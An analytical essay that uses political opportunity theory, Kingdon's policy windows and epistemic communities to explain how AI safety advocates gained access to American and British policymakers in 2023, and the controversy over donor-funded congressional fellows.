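# Political opportunity structures and AI safety advocates' access to governments

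## What is a political opportunity structure?

A political opportunity structure is the set of features of a political system that a movement can't control and that affect how likely it is to act and to succeed. These include voting rules, the party in office, the movement's allies inside government and how ready the police are to break up a march. The system opens to a movement when changes in these features give it access to decision-makers, and closes when that access shrinks. Sociologists and political scientists developed the idea from the 1970s onward, mostly by studying protest in the United States and Western Europe. The idea also applies to the recent history of AI safety advocates, the people and organisations that press governments to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They gained access to the American and British governments in 2023, and that access shrank after 2024.

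The theory is meant to explain why a movement whose arguments stay the same can fail for years and then win, or win and then lose. American farm workers organised in the 1940s and again in the 1960s, and the later movement did far better. The sociologists Craig Jenkins and Charles Perrow compared the two. According to the political scientist Sidney Tarrow in *Power in Movement* (2011), they attributed the difference to outside supporters, whom the United Farm Workers of the 1960s had and the earlier organisers lacked.

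Tarrow's example is the Great Depression. Workers normally strike more in good times, when employers need them, so mass unemployment should have discouraged strikes. In Britain it mostly did, and in Germany the Nazis crushed the labour movement. But French and American workers struck and occupied factories on an unprecedented scale. Workers in all four countries had lost jobs, so Tarrow attributes the difference to the reforming governments that took office in the United States in 1933 and France in 1936, which showed little willingness to help employers suppress strikes.

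### From city protests to a general model

By 1970, the political scientist Michael Lipsky had complained that analysts readily described communist regimes as thawing or retrenching but treated the American system as if it never changed (McAdam, 1996, *Conceptual origins, current problems, future direction*).

Peter Eisinger, another political scientist, named the idea and gave it a first test. In *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (Eisinger 1972, published in final form in 1973), he argued that what groups do in politics depends on both their resources and the weak spots and barriers in the political system they face. His team read local newspapers from 43 cities for May to October 1968 and identified 120 protests aimed at city government.

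He had two hypotheses. If protest comes from frustration, the most closed cities should have the most of it. If it comes from impatience, it should peak in partly open cities, where people have seen that officials can be influenced and will no longer tolerate slow progress. The evidence leaned towards impatience, though the correlations were modest. Eleven of the 17 cities with an elected mayor had three or more protests, compared with 8 of the 26 run by a hired manager, whom voters cannot remove. Black residents also protested more in cities where their share of council seats was closer to their share of the population.

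Eisinger deliberately left riots out of his study because he thought they followed national events and had little to do with how a particular city governed itself. Later accounts, including Meyer's (2004) review, *Protest and Political Opportunities*, mistakenly describe his work as a study of riots.

Eisinger found that officials met or spoke with the protesters in 69 of the 120 cases but made concessions in only 18. He concluded that protest worked mainly as a way of gaining access to officials. This matters a good deal for AI safety, because a movement can have plenty of access without getting much of what it wants.

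A decade later, the sociologist Doug McAdam built a general account of how movements rise and fall. His *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency, 1930-1970*, first published in 1982, follows the American civil rights movement from its beginnings in 1955–60 through its heyday in 1961–65 and decline in 1966–70. In his "political process" model, a movement needs political opportunity, organisational strength and what McAdam called cognitive liberation, a shared belief that the situation is unjust and that people can change it by acting together.

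In Meyer's summary of the case, the opportunity developed over decades as the South's cotton economy collapsed, black southerners moved to northern cities, and lynchings declined. These changes made organising less dangerous and black voters worth courting. McAdam traces the organisational strength to black churches, black colleges and the southern chapters of the NAACP, the country's main civil rights association. The Supreme Court's 1954 ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*, which struck down segregated public schools, did much to spread the belief, as activists used the ruling to persuade people that they could challenge segregation elsewhere too. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson then spoke up for civil rights, and their administrations gave organisers some protection.

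The same factors explain the movement's decline. Activists disagreed over aims and tactics, urban riots reduced sympathy for the movement and brought repression, and the federal government had less to offer because it was short of money and political room to act.

McAdam later objected, in *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement* (1999), to the "wooden" way in which scholars applied the model, as though a change in institutions compelled people to act. He pointed out that the movement's origins in churches do not explain how ministers and congregations were persuaded to see a church as a place to organise a political struggle. Tarrow likewise holds that an opportunity nobody perceives might as well not exist. Before 1989, for example, the citizens of Eastern Europe did not know how weak their governments were. People can also see an opening that isn't there. During Mao's Hundred Flowers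 campaign, Chinese dissidents spoke out because the regime seemed to be relaxing its control, and the regime used the campaign to identify them.

### The four dimensions

"Political environment" is a broad term, so scholars have tried to specify which parts of it matter. McAdam's 1996 list has four dimensions.

The openness of institutions is how easily outsiders can reach decision-makers. In the late 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms gave Soviet groups that wanted liberalisation a lawful way to press for it. Nationalists in the outlying republics then used the same openings to try to leave the Soviet Union.

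The stability of elite alignments refers to how settled the coalitions in power are. In the 1950s the segregationist wing of the Democratic Party was losing members to the Republicans, while black voters were moving to cities where they could have more influence. Kennedy then won the presidency by a very narrow margin. According to Tarrow, these electoral pressures moved the Kennedy administration from stalling on civil rights to taking the initiative.

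An elite ally is a person with power inside government, a party, a company or a foundation who advances a movement's aims. An ally can speak for the movement in meetings it cannot attend, negotiate for it, or protect it from repression. The sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups and found that having political allies was closely related to success.

The last dimension is the state's capacity and will to repress. The communist governments of Eastern Europe lost much of theirs when Gorbachev warned them that the Red Army would no longer protect them. Repression doesn't always involve police or soldiers. Tarrow cites Steven Barkan's comparison of southern cities during the civil rights struggle, which found that cities that fought the movement in court resisted desegregation longer than those that sent in the police. States can also cut off funds or tighten the tax rules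 for non-profit organisations. These legal and financial methods are probably the most relevant to a movement made up of researchers and lobbyists.

Tarrow's own list is slightly different because he counts splits within the elite as a separate kind of opportunity and classifies repression as a threat. These differences matter little to the history of AI safety.

### What lasts and what changes

Some of these features outlast any one government, and federalism is the standard example. A country that divides power between a national government and its states gives a movement several places to try, so a defeat in one need not end the campaign. American temperance campaigners in the nineteenth century found the national government too hard to move, so they turned to state legislatures and town governments, where they had more influence. A country's habits in dealing with critics can also last.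 In research on European protest that Tarrow draws on, Hanspeter Kriesi and his colleagues contrast Switzerland, which tends to bring challengers in and has many protests but little violence, with France, which tends to shut them out and has more confrontation.

Other features can change suddenly, as when a minister resigns, a party loses its majority, or a president with different allies takes office. Even a state's strength can change over time. Tarrow notes that the French state looked formidable under Charles de Gaulle and much less so under his divided successors.

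Tarrow calls changeable openings "fickle friends". A movement that creates an opening cannot control who uses it next. The New Forum activists who helped lead the 1989 protests in East Germany soon lost out to the established political parties. Politicians take up a movement's cause when it suits their own policies and careers, and they can drop it for the same reason. A movement's success may also provoke its opponents, as the Supreme Court's abortion rulings of the early 1970s provoked the religious groups that built the anti-abortion movement.

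Movements can partly protect themselves against the loss of a political opening. Gamson found that the most successful groups in his sample had asked for increased access rather than new benefits, and they could use that access again later. The Polish trade union Solidarity did something similar in 1980–81 when it held out for the legal right to organise rather than immediate gains. Such a group tries to turn a temporary opening into a lasting feature of the political system. Its success depends a lot on how hard it would be for the next government to withdraw the concession.

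### The protest cycle

Movements also affect one another, often within months. Tarrow uses the term protest cycle for a period in which conflict spreads across a society, peaks and then declines through exhaustion, reform or repression. His main historical case is the wave of revolutions that crossed Europe in 1848.

The first challengers in a cycle, whom Tarrow calls early risers, tend to make narrow demands on behalf of their own group. In France they were respectable liberals who held a series of legal banquets to campaign for extending the vote to more people. Others learned from watching them that the authorities were vulnerable, and this mattered more than what the liberals won.

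The conflict then spreads to groups with fewer resources and less experience. After Parisians revolted in February 1848, unrest reached Italy, Belgium, Germany and the Habsburg lands, where people who had heard about the Paris barricades built their own. Groups that join late often do badly. In the early 2000s, opposition movements in Central Asia tried to copy the electoral revolutions of Serbia and Ukraine, but they were weaker than the groups they imitated, and their rulers expected the attempt.

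As more people join in, organisations multiply and begin to compete for the same supporters. They compete over ideas and over who leads, and both kinds of rivalry reward groups that can show they are bolder than the rest.

Meanwhile, people get tired. Protest takes time and money and is sometimes dangerous, and a clever government may simply wait. The least committed supporters, who are generally the moderates, leave first, so those who remain are on average more militant than the movement was at its height. Leaders can then either soften their demands to win back numbers and strike a deal, or sharpen them to keep the activists they still have.

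The movement splits as its leaders choose different strategies. Some enter institutions by standing for election, negotiating or taking jobs. The American campaign for a nuclear freeze did this in the 1980s, moving from town meetings to national politics, where a wing of the Democratic Party took it up and it became less radical. Others radicalise, and a few turn to violence. Tarrow stresses that institutionalisation and radicalisation happen at the same time and reinforce each other. Governments speed up the split when they make concessions to the moderates and repress the rest. Reform may follow, but it is seldom what the protesters asked for, and it may not last. By the end of 1848, the Prussian crown had withdrawn reforms it had granted that spring.

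How well all this predicts the fortunes of real movements is a matter of dispute, and the tests have given mixed results.

### AI safety advocates

AI safety advocates fear that companies will build systems that people cannot control, or that help someone make a biological weapon or mount a devastating cyberattack. Some think human extinction is a real possibility. They worry mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many advocates have ties to effective altruism, though plenty do not consider themselves effective altruists. The movement formed around Oxford at the end of the 2000s and urges people to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of its followers decided that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of both. The field's biggest funder has been Open Philanthropy,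 renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another important donor.

For years most AI safety advocates preferred an inside strategy, which seeks influence through advice, staffing and lobbying, to an outside strategy of public campaigns, protest and elections. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes advocates doing safety research at the leading AI companies, working on legislation in government and arguing for caution at think tanks. Protests stayed tiny. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Temperament may be part of the reason, but Eisinger's and Tarrow's work suggests a simpler explanation, that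 people who can get meetings with officials rarely feel the need to protest. The advocates had rare expertise and generous donors, and for a while that was enough to get them meetings. But this approach left them heavily dependent on elite allies, because they had few members or voters to call on if those allies left.

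## How well does the theory predict when movements gain ground?

Most research on political opportunities consists of histories of single movements, written by people who already knew the outcome. A proper test would define an opening in advance and compare the years or places that had one with those that didn't. When Meyer reviewed the field in 2004, he found relatively few studies that tested the theory against rival explanations. The main ones count protests by excluded groups, so they are only indirect evidence about AI safety advocates, who rarely protest.

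### Fifty years of civil rights protest

The sociologist Charles Tilly turned Eisinger's idea about partly open cities into a general claim. Few people protest when they have an easy, routine way to get what they want, and people cannot organise when the authorities repress them thoroughly. Protest should therefore rise as a political system opens and fall again once it is open enough. Eisinger's comparisons of mayors and council seats are mostly evidence about the rise, and better evidence for the fall came thirty years later.

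Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003), in *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997*, combined McAdam's counts of nonviolent protests with their own, taken from the *New York Times* index. Protests averaged about 28 a year over the fifty years and peaked at 240 in 1965. They estimated how the number of protests varied with political conditions, controlling for grievances and NAACP membership.

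Many of the findings fit the theory. Other things being equal, protests were more than twice as common in years of divided government, when different parties held the presidency and Congress. Protest also increased when a Democratic president had many northern Democrats in Congress. Each additional Black member of Congress was associated with about 11% fewer protests, consistent with the falling half of the curve.

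One large estimated effect is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Jenkins and his co-authors reasoned that Republican presidents before 1968 had reason to support civil rights, because segregation embarrassed the United States in its rivalry with the Soviet Union, and that their re-election campaigns should therefore have encouraged protest. The estimated effect is more than tenfold. But it rests on only two years, 1956 and 1960, and 1960 counts only because they treat Vice-President Nixon as an incumbent. Those were also years of the Montgomery bus boycott and the lunch-counter sit-ins, so it's hard to believe that the Republican campaigns caused the increase in protest.

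Other predictions failed. Close presidential elections made no difference to the number of protests, although historians of the movement had considered them central. Republican re-election campaigns from 1968 onwards did not increase protest either, although the theory predicted that they would, by posing a threat. Protest did increase with the income gap between Black and white families, with American deaths in Vietnam (up to a point), with Black unemployment up to about 12%, and with NAACP membership in most versions of the model. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that opportunities, grievances and organisation all matter. Their main model accounts for about 91% of the variation, but it uses ten explanatory variables on fifty years of data, which makes the close fit less impressive.

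### Real openings and signals

A movement may want things other than a large number of protests. In *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, Meyer and Minkoff (2004) studied three outcomes for the civil rights movement from 1955 to 1985: the number of protests, the number of new civil rights organisations, and the annual budget of the federal Commission on Civil Rights, which they used as a measure of policy.

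Meyer and Minkoff also separated two ways an opening might work. A structural opening changes the real chance of success. When more Black citizens registered to vote, politicians had more reason to listen to them, whether or not activists noticed the change. A signal influences activists who notice it. If the president mentions civil rights in the State of the Union address, activists may decide that the time is right even though no rule has changed. The same event can do both, so they put a Democratic presidency in both models. They measured the structural factors in the same year as the outcome and nearly all the signals a year earlier, to give people time to react.

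The main results of their full models were as follows.

| Outcome | Structural model | Signal model |
|---|---|---|
| Protests | More under a Democratic president; fewer as civil rights funding grew | More with a larger Democratic majority in the House; fewer with more Black members of Congress |
| New organisations | More under a Democratic president and in presidential election years | More after media coverage and under a Democratic president; fewer after protests, funding increases, close congressional elections or presidential attention |
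| Commission's budget | Higher after 1965, under a Democratic president and with more protest | No significant effects |

A Democratic president helped with all three outcomes in the structural model, and the expected number of protests was 76% higher when one was in office. Almost no other factor had a consistent effect across the outcomes. Protest, for example, seems to have helped the Commission's budget but reduced the founding of new organisations. Testing only one outcome, or only one kind of political opening, would have led to a different account of the movement.

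The bottom row matters most for a movement that wants policy, and none of the signals in it had a detectable effect. The Commission's budget grew substantially between 1970 and 1978, while protest and the founding of organisations declined, which suggests that an institution can keep growing after the pressure behind it weakens. I wouldn't put much weight on this, since one small agency's budget is a limited measure of policy and the data cover only 31 years.

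Ramos, in *Opportunity for Whom?* (2008), applied the same framework to Aboriginal politics in Canada. He counted 948 contentious actions between 1951 and 2000 in the *Globe and Mail*, including protests, lawsuits and media campaigns, and 510 new organisations in government records. He then analysed parts of the movement separately, because a political opening for a national organisation may be useless to people blocking a road.

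Under Conservative governments, national Aboriginal organisations acted less often, while traditionalists and warriors, who often ignored the elected band councils, acted more. Supreme Court decisions on Aboriginal issues also led traditionalists to act more and national organisations to act less. The budget of the federal department for Aboriginal affairs had the most consistent influence. When it was larger, most groups acted more and people founded more organisations of every type.

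That last result may not show causation, however. The department's budget grew gradually over the half-century, and Aboriginal mobilisation was much more widespread in the later decades than in the 1950s. Two things that both grow over time tend to correlate even if neither causes the other. One way to check is to test whether year-to-year changes in the budget and other conditions go with changes in activity. Ramos ran ten models of this kind, and nine failed to reach statistical significance. He takes this to mean that opportunities work slowly, through institutions, and do not act as triggers. That may be right, but the results would look the same if the budget and mobilisation were correlated partly because both happened to grow over the same period.

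The American and Canadian results also conflict. More federal spending on civil rights went with less protest in Meyer and Minkoff's data, while more spending on Aboriginal affairs went with more contentious action in Ramos's. Both studies class government spending as a structural opportunity. The results could be reconciled, for instance by the fact that the Canadian department funded Aboriginal organisations directly, but nobody could have used the theory to predict whether more spending would go with more protest or less.

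### The charge that it explains everything

Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, called the theory's main claims "tautological, trivial, inadequate, or just plain wrong", depending on how one reads them. If an opportunity is anything that helps people act together, movements need opportunities by definition. If it means only a short list such as McAdam's four dimensions, the list cannot explain most cases, and researchers add to it. One student of the 1989 revolts in Eastern Europe added the legitimacy of the state and the international environment. Another, writing about American opposition to Ronald Reagan's policy in Central America, counted Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although that was what the movement was protesting against.

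Scholars usually add factors to the theory's list of political opportunities after the fact. A historian who knows that a movement succeeded can always find something that helped it and call that a political opportunity.

Goodwin and Jasper's second complaint is that the theory treats choices as fixed conditions. McAdam's fourth dimension covers both a state's capacity to repress and its willingness to do so, but willingness is a choice. The American government has far more repressive capacity than it had a century ago, yet it is less likely to send troops against strikers. The theory is also weak on culture. McAdam described Martin Luther King's Christian themes as an effective way to "frame" the struggle for white Americans. Goodwin and Jasper reply that King was a Baptist minister who presumably believed what he preached.

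Some cases contradict the theory's predictions. The gay rights movement took off after the Stonewall riot of June 1969, a few months into Nixon's presidency, when McAdam himself thought that opportunities were shrinking. In Central America, indiscriminate state violence at first drove more people into opposition. Even an ally in power, who brings resources, can weaken a movement's independence and alienate its supporters.

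Defenders of the theory have mostly conceded that researchers used the term "political opportunity" loosely. Meyer and Minkoff argue that researchers should keep the concept but specify the opening and the outcome they mean. Some of the contrary cases then look less damaging, because the conditions that help a movement recruit differ from those that help it change policy. A hostile government can improve the first while ruining the second, as Meyer had found in American peace movements. To the criticism that the theory neglects activists' choices, Meyer replies that one cannot judge whether they chose well without knowing what their circumstances allowed. Jenkins and colleagues answered a different set of sceptics, who held that protest is predictable only from one episode to the next, by pointing to a fairly short list of factors that tracked protest across five decades.

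I think these replies save the theory by narrowing it to claims about particular openings, movements and outcomes. The claim with the best support in the American data is that having an ally in the White House helps. Anyone who doesn't commit to a prediction first is still open to the charge of explaining outcomes afterwards.

### What would count against it

If political opportunities explain AI safety advocates' access to governments, changes in who governs or which officials are sympathetic should come before changes in access. Britain changed government in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025. If access shrank in both countries at the same time and by the same amount, a shared cause, such as commercial competition over AI, would explain it better. It would also count against the theory if advocates kept their access after their allies left office, or lost it while the same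 allies remained in office with the same power.

The obvious alternative explanations for access are the advocates' resources and public attention. Resources would be the better explanation if access followed donors' spending regardless of who was in power, and public attention would be the better one if access followed alarming news about AI under both friendly and unfriendly governments.

None of this is a statistical test. With only one movement and two countries, several explanations will fit the evidence, and the most one can do is look for moments when they imply different outcomes.

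### Does it fit a network of experts?

The theory grew out of studies of people excluded from the political system. McAdam's early definition of a social movement specified that its members were excluded. AI safety advocates were never excluded in that way. Goodwin and Jasper point out that people with full citizenship rights do not need to wait for the state to stop repressing them.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest, as an idea for further research, that powerful allies affect a movement's protest differently depending on whether it already has access to government. In their data, strong northern Democrats encouraged African-American protest, but other researchers had found that Democratic presidents reduced protest by feminists and students. On this account, a powerful ally makes protest safer and more likely to work for outsiders. People who already have access risk offending the officials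 who let them in, so they stay quiet while their allies govern and protest when those allies lose power. Applied to AI safety, the idea predicts few protests while advocates have access and more public campaigning after they lose it.

Ramos tested Meyer's related idea that some activists keep campaigning whatever the conditions, while others, usually the more professional, wait for a good moment. A movement of lobbyists and researchers should be one that waits. Ramos concludes that professional groups respond most to opportunities, but his results are less clear. In the models that compare conditions and actions in the same year, national organisations responded to four of his measures and unaffiliated individuals to five.

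A well-funded network also makes the definition of an opportunity harder to apply, because opportunities are supposed to be outside the movement's control. When donors pay for the policy fellow who briefs a senator, the movement has helped create its own ally. It still cannot control whether the senator keeps the seat or whether the next senator wants the briefing.

Two other theories were designed for people who work close to government. The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people involved in American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argues that recognised problems, worked-out proposals and political conditions develop largely separately. A policy window is a short period in which they coincide. An accident or an election can open one, and advocates who have a proposal ready can then present it as a solution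 to the problem of the day. The window may close because officials feel they have dealt with the matter, the event fades from the news, or key people leave their posts.

Unlike political opportunity theory, Kingdon's theory therefore predicts what governments will adopt after a crisis. It predicts that they will choose proposals that already exist, even ones that fit the problem badly, and that advocates who start drafting after the crisis will be too late. It also implies that advocates can have less access even while all their allies are still in post, because ministers have passed something and moved on to other business.

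Meyer and Minkoff found that when a president drew attention to civil rights, activists founded fewer organisations and, on weaker evidence, protested more. They use the idea of a window of opportunity to explain this odd result. Activists may have thought that the chance would be brief and put their effort into using it. If so, movements are tempted during a window to neglect the organisations they will need afterwards. Goodwin and Jasper dislike the window metaphor because it suggests that politics is either open or shut. They think institutions mostly steer people towards some kinds of action and away from others, for example towards a consultation and away from a march.

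The other theory concerns epistemic communities, a term the political scientist Peter Haas popularized in a 1992 article in *International Organization*. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Officials turn to such experts when they face a technical problem and don't know what their choices will lead to. In one of Haas's cases, the Mediterranean cleanup that began in the 1970s, governments supported pollution controls most when marine scientists had gained posts in their ministries.

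On this view, the experts' influence depends on officials' uncertainty and on the experts' agreement with one another. It could survive a change of party if the experts kept their posts and the new ministers still needed their expertise, but it would weaken if the experts disagreed publicly. This is a problem for AI safety because the wider field has never agreed about catastrophic risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have warned that advanced AI could threaten human survival, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has dismissed the idea. A government that dislikes the advocates' advice can find an eminent scientist who also rejects it.

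The three theories differ most clearly when a friendly minister loses office. Under political opportunity theory, the advocates should lose access too, unless they have other allies in the new government. Kingdon's theory suggests that the outcome depends on whether they got their proposal adopted before attention moved on. Haas's theory emphasizes the civil servants and scientists who worked under the minister and may still be in their posts.

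## Why did Washington and London open to AI safety in 2023?

Neither country changed its government in 2023. Joe Biden had been president since January 2021, and Rishi Sunak had become prime minister in October 2022. In March 2023 British ministers thought it too early to regulate the most advanced AI models, but by June Sunak was planning a world summit on their dangers. In Washington, senators were soon hearing testimony about threats to human survival. These changes are somewhat hard to explain with a theory that focuses first on who governs.

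### From ChatGPT to the summit

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025). They wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank within the network of AI safety advocates, so they are describing events in which their own side took part.

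On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No laboratory did, but the letter drew over 30,000 signatories, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). They included Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the British technology investor Ian Hogarth.

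A week later the British government published a white paper on AI regulation. Ministers acknowledged that models like ChatGPT might need attention but called specific rules for them "premature". They also announced £100 million for a taskforce, intended mainly, at that stage, to give Britain its own AI capability. So four months after ChatGPT's release, the government was not convinced that it faced an emergency.

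Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the risks of AI. On 4 May Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. On 24 May Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Sunak, and the UK government published a joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023) reported that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Ritchie and colleagues add that the executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

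On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the three executives who had just met Sunak.

Sunak announced the summit in June, when policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). He said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". He refocused the taskforce on safety and appointed Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter three months earlier, to lead it.

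Congress moved more slowly. On 13 September Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, held the first of nine AI Insight Forums, where senators questioned technology executives and researchers without the press or public present. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the British summit opened at Bletchley Park two days later.

### Two kinds of access

McAdam's first dimension is the openness of institutions, and Washington and London were open in different ways. In London, a few people could change AI policy. Sunak could call a summit or redirect a taskforce without a new law. He also had many friends in Silicon Valley. Hassabis briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

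Advocates had reached Downing Street before 2023, but with much less effect. A former member of the team around Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, recalls in The Spectator's *Mind games* (2023) that the team often spoke with AI researchers and grew more worried by what it heard. Johnson warned the United Nations about "pink-eyed terminators" in 2019. But his government's 2021 AI strategy dealt mainly with bias, transparency and jobs, and discussed catastrophic risks only in a section near the end that proposed further work.

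Advocates had many more places to seek access in Washington than in London, including a hundred Senate offices, the committees of both houses and a long list of agencies. Washington also had very few people who understood AI. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and its budgets for expert staff had shrunk. Congress was open in large part because of this staff shortage. In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, an investigation for Politico, Bordelon (2023) describes how outside groups filled the gap by paying for temporary staff, known as fellows. A senator who needed someone to explain large language models could get a fellow whose salary was paid by a foundation or a company.

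### Before the parties took sides

In the civil rights case, opportunity came from an old coalition breaking up, whereas on AI no coalitions had formed yet. Schumer wanted a bipartisan law, on the model of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidised American chip factories. According to Axios' *Republican AI staffers to watch* (2023), he chose the Republican Todd Young, who had helped pass that act, to help write the AI legislation. The other two senators in his group were Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican. Separately, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI.

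This openness lasted into 2024. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a framework in which four senators (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) warned that advanced AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

In Britain the government's critics mostly wanted it to do more. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the pause letter in the Commons and argued that companies should have to show their systems are safe. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, dismissed the white paper's plans as "toothless exhortation". Labour's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, called Sunak an "inaction man" for refusing to bind the companies by law. Sunak's own side objected most loudly to inviting China to the summit.

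It was easy for these politicians to agree, though, because in 2023 neither legislature had to vote on a frontier AI law that would cost companies money. Nobody learned how many of them would have supported one.

Repression, the last of McAdam's dimensions, hardly comes into it. Neither government had any reason to silence people whom it was asking for advice.

### Why a prime minister and a president listened

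Sunak's motives are fairly easy to reconstruct. He enjoyed talking about technology and wanted economic growth. Outside the European Union, Britain needed something to lead, and his government wanted to show it could offer a flexible alternative to European rules. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, interprets the effort behind the summit as a sign that Sunak was thinking about his legacy. AI safety gave him a world role at little cost to business. In a speech days before the summit, he said that companies should not be "marking their own homework" and that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

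American and British officials saw earlier technologies as a warning about AI. In April 2023 Biden told his science advisers that social media had already shown the harm that powerful technology can do without safeguards. Blumenthal opened the hearing with Altman by saying that Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media and had an obligation to do better on AI. British officials drew a similar lesson from the internet as a whole. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, an essay from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, defends the summit by arguing that no such meeting took place a generation earlier, and that cyberattacks and online harms are the result.

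This regret helped AI safety advocates because it was an argument for acting before anyone could prove the damage, and they needed governments to accept that argument. But Biden mostly regretted social media's effects on children, privacy and public debate, which have little to do with losing control of an AI system.

### Years of preparation

The advocates were ready because their donors had been paying for expertise long before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that opened in 2019, and another $42 million in 2021. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then became head of RAND, one of the largest American think tanks. In the spring of 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND over $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity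 and let Matheny decide how to spend it.

While he was in the White House, Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. According to government records cited in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he did so through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. In Buchanan's case, Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it each month.

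The Horizon Institute for Public Service did something similar on a larger scale, with donors' money. It trains people with technical knowledge and places them as fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group. By the autumn of 2023, Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

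The network also had a proposal ready, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed several people a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. This was a month before Altman recommended licences to the Senate. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) likewise writes that organisations worried about frontier AI saw a window opening and worked hard to use it.

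In Britain, advocates' links to government were more personal. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told an effective altruism conference in London in June that people who cared about AI safety should consider joining the government or taking a secondment there. A policy specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, was arranging to spend a day a week in the technology ministry before the summit. A government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had influenced its AI policy.

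### The dispute over the money

Most of what the public knows about the American side comes from Politico. Its reporter Brendan Bordelon published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* on 13 October 2023, two weeks before the executive order. He reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon, and that some of those in Congress appeared to be helping write bills.

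Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not work on matters in which their funder has an interest. He thought Open Philanthropy had such an interest because of its ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, objected that routing the money through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the fellows came from.

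Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no particular policy, does not select fellows for their views on long-term risk and does not direct them to particular offices. He would not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. However, Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks but also welcomed ideological diversity. Moskovitz said any profit from Anthropic would go to his philanthropy. The senators' offices said senators make their own decisions, and Young's office added that his fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI.

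The claim that the network served the AI companies is weaker than the complaint about disclosure. Alstott and Matheny wanted licensing, and so did Altman, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". That makes it harder to argue that the network was working for Anthropic. The complaint about disclosure is harder to answer because a congressional office gains little by concealing who pays its staff, and a good deal of trust depends on its being open about this.

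In December Bordelon reported that companies were also funding fellows in Congress, and more directly. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in government for fifty years, had put six AI fellows into Senate offices and a committee. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, and Horizon contributed $150,000. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had proposed the idea to AAAS's head over dinner in July. AAAS said that none of the companies could influence who became a fellow or where they went.

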